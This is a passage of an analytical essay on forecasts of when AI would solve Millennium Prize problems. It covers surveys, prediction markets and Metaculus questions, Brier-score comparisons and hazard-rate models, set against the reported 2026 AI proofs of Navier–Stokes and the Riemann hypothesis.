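In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers expected AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in about 22 years, or around 2045. They expected to wait about 27 years, until around 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem, but the actual wait was about three years. AI Impacts asked each person about only a few of the tasks, so each of these dates is based on answers from far fewer than 2,778 people.

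William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled mainly theorists about P versus NP since 2002. In the first poll, he asked when anyone, human or machine, would settle the problem. Of 100 respondents, five expected an answer by 2009 and another 12 expected one between 2010 and 2019. All 17 were too early, since the problem was still open in December 2026. Sixty-two of the 100 expected an answer before 2100. That share was 53% in his 2012 poll and 66% in his 2019 poll, so theorists were about as optimistic in 2019 as in 2002.

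### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

One Metaculus question asked when each of the six Millennium problems then open would be solved. In or after November 2025, the median answer from its 21 forecasters was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem. Another Metaculus question, about the Riemann hypothesis alone, had a median in the 2040s in July 2026, according to Zvi. By mid-November it had moved to 2035, as Häggström also notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026).

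These dates are easier to compare with the historical record when converted to yearly chances. As with the half-life, a median date *T* years away corresponds to a constant hazard rate of ln 2 / *T*.

| Forecast made | Median date | Years away | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In or after November 2025 | December 2059 | About 34 | 2% |
| July 2026 | 2040s | 14 to 23 | 3% to 5% |
| Days before 20 November 2026 | 2035 | About 9 | 8% |

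Even the first of these is more than three times the historical rate for famous conjectures, and the last is about 13 times that rate. So the forecasters had allowed for AI, and their estimates were moving in the right direction. But even at 8% a year, the chance of a proof in the last six weeks of 2026 was just under 1%.

The Metaculus figure may have been out of date. Zvi points out that many users don't update their predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

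Terence Tao was even further off, speculating in October 2026 that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. He said this in a recorded conversation, so it was a looser kind of forecast than one with a probability and written rules. Still, few people knew more about both the problem and the new tools, and OpenAI's mass release had just included a proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8.

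Traders also thought a quick proof was unlikely. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, the odds of AI solving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 were low until the announcement, according to Williams. On Manifold, which uses play money, the probability of an AI program resolving the hypothesis before 2035 was 41.9% around the middle of 2026, with 85 forecasters taking part, according to the market-tracking site Coinrithm.

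AI models did no better. Zvi describes an exchange, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Someone who knew nothing about AI would have given a similar forecast, since the historical hazard rate implies about 0.065% for 40 days. Claude later acknowledged that it should have taken the question itself as a hint that the proof might already exist.

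Specialists also had trouble predicting just the order in which AI would solve the problems. A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?* (Bischoff, 2026) listed the five remaining Millennium problems in the order most experts expected AI to solve them. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the solutions in fractions of a certain type of equation, was first on the list. It was still open when the Riemann hypothesis was solved about two months later.

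### When would a Millennium problem fall?

Forecasts varied more on questions about the Millennium problems as a group, and the most optimistic crowd was one of the largest. On Metaculus, 182 forecasters answered *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, and by early 2025 they had settled on a 58% chance. A solution by either people or AI would count.

Another Metaculus question about nearly the same event produced a much later forecast, so there is no single Metaculus forecast to quote. In or after November 2025, 61 forecasters gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, and a 25% chance of one before October 2028. This group had seen more of AI's progress, so its forecast should if anything have been earlier. The difference probably reflects who answered each question and how they understood "solved".

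Forecasters thought AI probably would not solve the next Millennium Prize Problem. On the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% in a forecast from November 2025 or later. Six years after the question opened, Navier–Stokes became the next problem to be solved, and AI did most of the work.

The strictest version of the question required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median was December 2033 with 14 forecasters, December 2035 with 17, and June 2035 with 20. The two-year shift came from a few people joining or changing their forecasts. An announcement doesn't meet the journal condition, and whether the AI worked "independently"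 is debatable, because OpenAI says people assigned agents and passed ideas between groups.

Manifold's traders were somewhat more hopeful than the LEAP panel. While all six problems were open, the 173 traders on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. The 53 traders on *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* also gave a 31% chance of a solution by the end of 2029. The second market's headline date was March 2034, about seven and a half years after OpenAI's announcement.

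### One of 129 conjectures

In late 2025, traders on the Manifold market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that AI would solve one before 2027. In or after March 2026, they put that chance at 29% and gave even odds of a solution before 2029.

The rules require the AI to have done more than 90% of the work if it collaborated with people. If a conjecture has several parts or versions, the proof must cover all the parts or the strongest version. Most of the mathematical community must also accept the result.

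Two of 2026's famous solutions concern conjectures among the 129, but neither clearly meets these rules. The Jacobian counterexample refutes the conjecture as a claim about all dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open. The Riemann proof covers the whole hypothesis, but Alpöge guided the work, and it would be hard to show that he contributed less than a tenth of it. Someone who correctly predicted in 2025 that AI would help settle one of these conjectures within about a year could therefore still lose money on this market.

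Only 24 people had traded in the market by the spring, and its prices were inconsistent. They implied a 68% chance of a solution before 2032 but a 66% chance before 2033, even though any solution before 2032 is also a solution before 2033. A trader could have bought "no" for 2032 at 32 and "yes" for 2033 at 66, paying 98 for a pair certain to return at least 100. The same mistake had been there in late 2025, when the prices implied 65% and 63%. In a busy market, somebody would have taken the profit and corrected the prices.

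Other markets had even less trading. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders, who had exchanged 282 units of play money in total, less than a third of what the site gives each new user. They put 75% on no proof, 20% on a collaboration between people and AI, 3% on AI alone and 1.7% on people alone. They were right that a proof would most likely come from a collaboration, but "no proof" could still win because the market requires publication in a prestigious journal.

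### Hassabis, Harmonic and a lost bet

Mayland recalls that at the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which would have meant mid-2026. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI announced a solution to it on 8 September 2026. Hassabis was nearly right about the date and, if the press reports were accurate, right about the problem, but another company announced a solution first.

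In a 2024 interview, summarised in the note *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim suggested that people and AI together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. Both happened in 2026, two and three years before those dates, even though Tenev and Achim had a commercial reason to be optimistic as the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics.

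Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts expected much slower AI progress in general than the leaders of the top AI companies did. The company leaders' forecasts about open mathematical problems have been more accurate so far, but they have made very few such forecasts.

The mathematician Daniel Litt put money on the sceptical side. In March 2025, Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, complained on social media about exaggerated claims for AI. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu responded by proposing a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, they agreed on these terms:

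- Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI models could autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025.
- Litt would judge the quality.
- Besiroglu staked $250, and Litt promised to pay three times as much if he lost.

At those odds, Litt would break even with a 25% chance of AI succeeding, so he must have thought the chance was lower. He doubted that AI would succeed alone, but separately called it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper by then.

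Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet meant to last about five years. OpenAI had just announced ten new results, but nobody had yet met the terms of the bet. Litt said he expected them to be met very soon. His concession is therefore itself a forecast, and strictly speaking his original forecast hasn't been tested.

He also found that the question measured something narrower than he had intended. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals*-quality paper could write any other. In August he said this was "definitely not true", because the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

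### Which forecasts were right, and which were too early?

The table sets the main forecasts beside what had happened by early December 2026.

| Made | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gasarch's 100 respondents | P versus NP settled | By 2019, according to 17 of them | Still open |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters; specialists | AI wins Olympiad gold | 2035; 2030 | July 2025 |
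| 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | AI able to solve a problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2050 | September 2026 |
| 2024 | Tenev and Achim | People and AI prove the Riemann hypothesis | By 2029 | November 2026 |
| Early 2025 | Hassabis | AI solves a Millennium problem | About mid-2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI |
| By early 2025 | 182 Metaculus users | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% | Two proofs, no prize decision |
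| March 2025 | Litt | AI alone writes papers of *Annals* quality by 2030 | Below 25% | Conceded before the terms were met |
| August to September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves or substantially helps with a Millennium problem by 2030 | 20.4% | Solved, awaiting recognition |
| Spring 2026 | 24 Manifold traders | AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% | Depends on the rules |
| 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Further Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% | Riemann proof in November |
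| October 2026 | Tao | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis resolved | 2035 | November 2026 |

Events forecast at 10% should happen about one time in ten, so one such event happening doesn't refute the forecast. Forecasters therefore use scores that reward accuracy over many questions. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the announced proofs count as solutions, the Metaculus users' 58% scores 0.18 and the superforecasters' 10% scores 0.81.

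Most of these questions depend on the same two events, so a list of poor scores can exaggerate how much went wrong. A dozen forecasts failed when OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes and when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is closer to two mistakes than to 12. However, the Olympiad forecast had failed in the same direction a year earlier.

Some forecasts of "not yet" were correct. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa asked about the period before July 2025 in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The median of the 73 forecasters was 1%, and no AI solved one by then. On Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, 38 traders put the probability at 3%, and the proof came from someone at Anthropic. Neither success shows much skill at timing, because a person who thought AI would never solve such a problem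 would have done equally well on the first question, and the second was mainly about which company would find the proof first.

Predictions about AI in mathematics have been too early less often than predictions about AI generally. AI Forecast Ledger follows 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI, and five had been settled by 4 September 2026. The only one that came true was the prediction of Olympiad gold. The other four were predictions of too much progress too soon, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and five are too few for a reliable success rate. But they are a reason not to conclude from mathematics alone that the boldest forecast about AI is usually the most accurate.

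## Why were so many forecasts too late?

Most forecasts were too late because forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and overestimated how much originality the problems would take. Many also treated a century of human failure as evidence about what a machine could do. Strict rules, outdated forecasts and company secrecy made the published dates look somewhat later than they should have, but they can't explain errors of ten or twenty years.

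### The fine print behind 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 on the LEAP question. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he said he started by looking for details that are "almost legalistic" but could decide the answer. He gave 2% because of one such detail, the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, a journal had to publish it by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed. The institute would then have had to recognise it as soon as the two years were up, although it had taken seven years to recognise Perelman's.

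The rule mattered less for the later dates, so for those he had to judge what AI could do. He didn't know how much weight to give its scores on mathematical benchmarks. He was also wary of assuming that a problem is difficult for AI just because it is difficult for people, because of Moravec's paradox. This is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. The biggest influence on his forecast was Hassabis's optimistic remark, so he had to decide how far to trust Hassabis. He then did a "pre-mortem", imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. He thought it more likely that he had underestimated progress than overestimated it.

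According to LEAP, the median expert gave 10% for 2027, five times Mayland's figure. That is too high given the calendar, so many experts were probably forecasting when AI would solve a problem rather than when the institute would recognise the solution. Experts with high forecasts also tended to interpret "substantially assist" to include any useful acceleration of joint work, while those with low forecasts looked for a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Mayland warns that a vague question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The median of their answers is then not a forecast of any single event.

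Under strict rules, a forecast that was wrong about AI can also score well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, had given a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". But if the LEAP rules apply to that forecast, the answer for 2027 will be no, and the 7% will earn a nearly perfect score. The answer for 2030 could also be no. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the institute can't consider it before 2029, and another seven-year gap would delay recognition until 2034.

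### One proof, three verdicts

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as a yes, a no or a "not yet" depending on the resolution rules. The table shows the outcome under three sets of rules, along with the Brier score (lower is better) of a forecaster who had put the chance of a yes at 20% on each question.

| What the rules require | Verdict in early December 2026 | Brier score of a 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
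| A reputable publication reports that AI solved the problem | Yes | 0.64 |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution (LEAP) | Not yet | None so far |
| AI solves it without any human help (a Manifold market) | No | 0.04, if nothing else qualifies in time |

The first set of rules is hypothetical, but Quanta Magazine's headline that AI had solved a Millennium problem would have satisfied it within days. The Clay Mathematics Institute also responded quickly, posting its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) on 11 September, but the announcement was not a prize decision.

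The strict Manifold market allows people only to set up the system and train it on publicly available knowledge. OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed ideas from group to group, which is human help that goes beyond setup and training. The condition on training data may not have been met either, because OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's sessions improved its models.

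A larger Manifold market, with 173 traders, has more lenient rules. People may prompt the model as long as they add no mathematical insights, and either a peer-reviewed paper or the institute's acceptance is enough. By OpenAI's account, all the ideas came from the agents or from published work, so this market could resolve yes once a journal accepts the proof. Two Manifold markets with nearly the same title could therefore resolve in opposite ways on the same proof.

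Some question writers made obvious mistakes. A Manifold version of clearthis and Caracoa's question listed "the Diophantine Equation" among the six open Millennium problems and left out P versus NP. Even the official rules caused arguments. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026) reported that mathematicians were debating whether OpenAI's result met the original prize criteria, although the official description accepts a proof of any of its four statements.

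Wording can explain only a limited delay. Waiting two to seven years for recognition would move a 2026 date to between 2028 and 2033, still far short of December 2059, Metaculus users' median forecast for the Riemann hypothesis a year earlier. Wording also can't explain Tao's forecast of 2050, which was not tied to any rules.

### A century of human effort

The historical hazard rate measures how often people solved famous problems with the tools they had. Once AI can solve them too, the total rate is the human rate plus the AI rate. The AI rate was practically zero throughout the period the data covers, so even a perfect estimate of the human rate, from centuries of records, would contain no information about the AI rate.

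Many LEAP panellists with low forecasts stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. AI models used the same argument. In *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, a demonstration by the AI company Opper, all six models answered no, and Grok 4.1 Fast's answer cited "historical stagnation".

Most forecasters raised their estimates to account for AI, but not by enough. The LEAP panel's forecast for 2030 gave AI a 20% chance, nearly double what the historical rate implied for all mathematicians together. That increase might have seemed generous in 2025, when no AI had solved a comparable problem.

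A count of calendar years doesn't capture how much more effort OpenAI could put into one problem. For Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would make at most 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The real total was lower because the run began with far fewer agents, and nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. Still, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

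Forecasters also misjudged what kind of thinking a solution would need. LEAP panellists with low forecasts wrote that the problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and several thought AI would first need an entirely new design. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Much of the work in 2026 did apply known techniques. OpenAI's agents, for example, solved Navier–Stokes with a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published. The mistake was to assume that known techniques could not solve such hard problems. Todd made a similar mistake by expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

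Todd gives two more reasons why forecasts were too late. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. The second is that benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially at first rather than linearly. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points every year starting from 2% gives 12% after five years, while doubling every year gives 64%. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

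### Forecasts that nobody updated

A published median can be out of date because it includes old forecasts that people haven't updated. Suppose nine people have forecast when a problem will be solved. Four of them revised their forecasts last week and now say 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2030. The other five haven't updated their forecasts from two years ago, which were 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2070. The median is 2045, although all four people who revised their forecasts expect a solution by 2030. Giving newer forecasts more weight reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

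This probably made the Metaculus date of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis somewhat too late, as Zvi suspected. But new forecasts were also too late. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. Tao made his guess about a month before the Riemann proof appeared. On Polymarket, the odds stayed low until the announcement, even though anyone who expected a proof could have made money by correcting the price.

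Traders reacted quickly afterwards, but not necessarily accurately. According to a post that Zvi quotes, the probability on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, even though the news was about a different problem. Zvi thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. He also thought the market's implied 16% chance of a confirmed solution within 37 days was too high.

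### What the companies knew

People outside the AI companies were forecasting without the latest evidence. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a checked proof about the Euler equations more than two weeks before they published it. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model, and Alpöge also used an unreleased model to solve the Riemann hypothesis, as Häggström notes. Alpöge's chronology ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement. The proof therefore already existed when outsiders were making forecasts in those four days, including any forecast of 2035.

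However, the companies' secrets were only days or weeks old, too recent to explain forecasts that were wrong by years. OpenAI began training its model on 28 August 2026, so nobody could have told the LEAP panel about its abilities a year earlier. The companies' own staff were surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of setting the model to work on all six open Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis as "an unreasonable challenge".

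Hassabis's remark was the most useful hint. LEAP reports that panellists with high forecasts frequently cited it, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Their suspicion was reasonable, since company leaders gain from optimism and a more neutral authority disagreed. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to the problems. Both statements were available to every panellist, so much of the error came from misjudging which one to believe.

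### AI forecasters made the same mistake

The general ability of AI systems improved quickly, and by 2026 the best ones could forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people, but this did not help them with the Riemann hypothesis. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested AI models on 464 Metaculus questions. The strongest models' Brier scores seemed better than the human crowd's, but were still clearly worse than a group of experts'.

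A year later that gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. In a separate contest on Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the lead at 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

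These results may overstate the systems' judgement. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to two other weaknesses, though the company certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in the outcome. Some of the supposedly harder questions can be answered from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. AI systems may also copy the market prices they are shown, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But de Neufville (2026) accepts the results in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, having argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville changed position partly because AI had begun solving open mathematical problems, and now works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

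Claude later decided that the biggest mistake behind its 0.05% forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was not treating the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a particular effort will prove the hypothesis within 40 days, and they are much more likely to ask if they have heard that somebody has proved it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much being asked the question could have changed the forecast. Claude's forecast of 0.05% is odds of about 1 to 2,000. If the question is 100 times as likely to come up when a proof exists as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 100 to 2,000, or a probability of about 5%. Even a factor of ten would have raised the forecast to 0.5%, the highest figure Claude had considered reasonable. The factor is a guess, but ten is not extreme. According to Zvi, Claude had also made several other mistakes, and nothing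 justified its confidence.

Forecasters can usually draw on a long record of similar cases, such as past elections or past Julys, but there was no case of AI solving a Millennium problem until September 2026. AI systems learn from the same history that people do, so when both give a low probability, their agreement adds little evidence. Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields have repeatedly led both people and AI systems to predict it too late.

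### How much do several misses prove?

A 10% forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, if the event happens, and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose 10% forecasts come true one time in ten will average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which is a good score, so a single score of 0.81 is weak evidence of a bad method.

Several misses are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether the events have a common cause. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of three events, all three happen, and 10% was the right probability for each. In the middle row of the table, AI had a 10% chance of improving unusually fast. Each event had an 80% chance if it did and about a 2.2% chance if it didn't, which keeps the overall probability of each event at 10%.

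| How the three events are related | Chance that all three happen |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Linked by the speed of AI progress | 5.1% |
| The same event under three names | 10% |

Three linked misses are only about twice as surprising as a single miss, whereas three independent misses would be almost impossible to attribute to bad luck. Forecasts that failed because of the same Navier–Stokes proof are linked, so they belong in the bottom row no matter how many websites published them.

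Todd's review covers more varied evidence. On a test of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability, most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasts for a difficult programming benchmark were also too low. These are different measurements, so they add evidence beyond the missed forecasts about mathematics, but they all depend on how fast AI models improve and belong in the middle row.

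Some predictions in Todd's review were about right or too early. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI development, and the heads of AI companies have mostly been slightly too optimistic. So forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's technical progress in 2025 and 2026, rather than everything about AI. Alexander reports that some specialists see no problem with the forecasts. Their view would be strong if the Riemann hypothesis were the only miss, but it is harder to defend after 18 months of errors mostly in the same direction.

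### Were the problems easier than people thought?

A problem that AI solves early may have been easier than people thought. Häggström describes this response to the Riemann proof and regards it mostly as a way to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion. The explanation is certainly right for some problems, such as the many Erdős questions that had stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. It may be partly right for Navier–Stokes, where Buckmaster says that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing the smooth-force approach that worked.

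The explanation that the problem was easier than expected is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of specialists had tried to prove. The proof may be simpler than it looks, and Alpöge expects people to shorten it enormously, but even a short proof can be very hard to find. If the hypothesis was easy only for a system that could combine a 1969 argument with theta lifts and write 17 million lines of checked code, then calling it "easier than expected" just describes what the system can do.

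Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepted that the hypothesis had been easier than expected. He replied that people should then worry that finding much more efficient methods for building AI "is 'easier than expected' too". If specialists misjudged the most studied problem in mathematics, their sense of what is hard elsewhere deserves less trust. But this doesn't show that better AI methods are easy to find, since people can also underestimate difficulty.

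The two explanations lead to different forecasts for the problems still open. If AI became much better at mathematics in general, forecasters should expect every remaining problem to be solved sooner. If the Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to AI, its proof is weaker evidence about P versus NP, and the market's jump from 5% to more than 50% is hard to justify.

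## How can one estimate when a remaining problem will be solved?

A forecaster can start from the historical hazard rate, raise it to allow for AI, and set aside some probability that the problem is beyond present methods. For P versus NP, this gives very roughly a 5% to 30% chance of a resolution before 2028. In late November 2026, a prediction market put the chance above 50%. Most of the gap comes from the estimated chance that present methods can settle the problem at all.

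### A hazard rate that grows

At the pre-AI rate of 0.59% a year for each problem, the chance of two or more Millennium solutions in 2026 was only about 1 in 2,000 (six problems make 15 pairs, each with a 0.0059² chance of both being solved). A constant hazard rate therefore no longer fits.

It is much harder to tell how far the rate has risen. Two solutions among six problems are consistent with any yearly chance from about 4% to 78% (95% confidence). That range runs from about seven times the old rate to more than 100 times.

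The simplest alternative is a rate that grows by a fixed proportion each year:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ e^(*gt*)

Here *h*₀ is the starting rate and *g* sets how fast the rate grows. If *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69, the rate doubles every year.

To find the chance that a problem is still open after *t* years, divide the time into short steps. In each step, the problem stays open with a probability of about 1 minus the hazard rate times the length of the step. Multiplying all these probabilities is the same as adding up the hazard in an exponent, and the sum approaches the area under the curve of *h*(*t*):

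chance still open = exp[−(*h*₀/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

If the rate starts at 0.59% and doubles every year, the problem has a 77% chance of staying open for five years and an 11% chance of staying open for eight. Setting the formula equal to one half gives a half-life of ln(1 + *g* ln 2/*h*₀)/*g*, which is 6.4 years here, compared with 117 years at a constant rate. The half-life is 3.7 years if the rate doubles every six months and 10.8 years if it doubles every two years.

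Errors in the historical data matter little in this model, because halving the starting rate adds only about one doubling time to the half-life. The growth rate matters far more, and nobody can measure it well. If, for illustration, the yearly doubling had begun at the start of 2023, the chance of two or more Millennium solutions in 2026 would have been about 5%, compared with 1 in 2,000.

Estimating the growth from 2026 alone gives absurd results. The rate that best matches two solutions among six problems is about 40% a year, nearly 70 times the earlier rate. If it rose by the same factor again, the average problem would last less than two weeks in 2027. The growth must slow down eventually, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

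### Problems within reach and beyond it

The main rival to the growing rate is a mixture of two kinds of problem. A share *q* is within reach of present methods and has a high hazard rate, *H*. The rest are out of reach and keep the old rate:

share still open = *q* e^(−*Ht*) + (1 − *q*) e^(−*h*₀*t*)

The table compares the two models for 100 problems, using illustrative inputs chosen so that both give 19 solutions in the first year. In the growing-rate model, the hazard rate doubles every year. In the mixture model, 30 problems have a hazard rate of 100% a year, which gives each a 63% chance of being solved within 12 months. The other 70 keep the old rate, which is small enough to ignore.

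| Year | Solutions with a growing rate | Solutions with a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 19 | 1 |
| Still open after year 4 | 4 | About 70 |

The two models look identical after one year. In the second year, the mixture model predicts fewer solutions, because most of the problems within reach have already been solved, while the growing-rate model predicts even more. A burst of solutions followed by a lull would therefore favour the mixture model.

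No lull had appeared by early December 2026, and there are too few remaining Millennium problems to detect one quickly. If each of the four had a one-in-three chance of being solved per year, there would still be a 20% chance that none was solved in a given year. Two such years in a row would be stronger evidence of a lull, because the chance of that would be only 4%. A lull could be detected sooner with a longer list of problems, though it could also mean that AI companies had moved their computing power to other work or stopped publishing.

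The mixture fits a single model's results well. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems on every attempt and failed every attempt at 63 others. But each better model can make new problems solvable, and a steady series of better models would look much like a growing hazard rate.

Mixtures also describe a forecaster's uncertainty about one event. Someone who isn't sure whether AI can solve a major conjecture should lower their estimate after each year without a solution, because the wait is evidence that AI can't. The spring 2026 prices on *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* followed this pattern. They implied an 18% chance of a first solution during 2027 if there had been none before, but an average of about 9% a year from 2029 to 2039.

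### What a price of 50% implies for P versus NP

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the possible ones. If P = NP, a fast method exists for this and for tens of thousands of equivalent problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean no such method exists.

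A forecast's implied hazard rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*, where *p* is the probability and *T* is the number of years it covers. The period from 25 November 2026 to the end of 2027 is 1.1 years, so a 50% chance implies a rate of 0.693/1.1, or 63% a year. This is about 107 times the old rate. The table compares it with earlier prices.

| Date | Forecast | Implied hazard rate per year | Multiple of the old rate |
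|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 33% that AI resolves it by 2050 | 1.7% | 3 |
| May 2026 | 45% that AI resolves it by 2050 | 2.5% | 4 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 5% that anyone resolves it before 2028 | 4.6% | 8 |
| Late November 2026 | Just over 50% that anyone resolves it before 2028 | 63% | 107 |

The first two prices come from Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?*, which had about 80 traders and counts a solution only if AI came up with a key part of the proof. They cover more than 20 years, so they are compatible with a low rate now and a higher one later. The last two come from a real-money market and are only about a week apart.

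There are good reasons to distrust that jump. Zvi called it an overreaction. He hadn't known the market existed until the finance writer Patrick McKenzie posted about it, which suggests that few people were trading. He also thought the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low and made no sense. Under a mixture, the odds could level off after 2028 but not fall.

The market's price implied a 16% chance of a solution in the last 37 days of 2026. That is a hazard rate of 172% a year, while the rate implied for 2027 is only about 52%. Traders may have been betting that a proof already existed. McKenzie stayed out of the market partly because he didn't think he had a better "whisper network" than the people buying. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the companies have achieved far more than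 they have published.

Such rumours could mislead a forecaster in two ways. They are mostly about breaking encryption, which might not require P = NP. And if a company did find a fast method for every such problem, it or the US government might consider the result too dangerous to release, so the market would resolve long after the discovery.

The next table shows how strongly the forecast depends on the multiplier. Each row assumes a constant hazard rate from 25 November 2026, and all the multipliers are illustrative.

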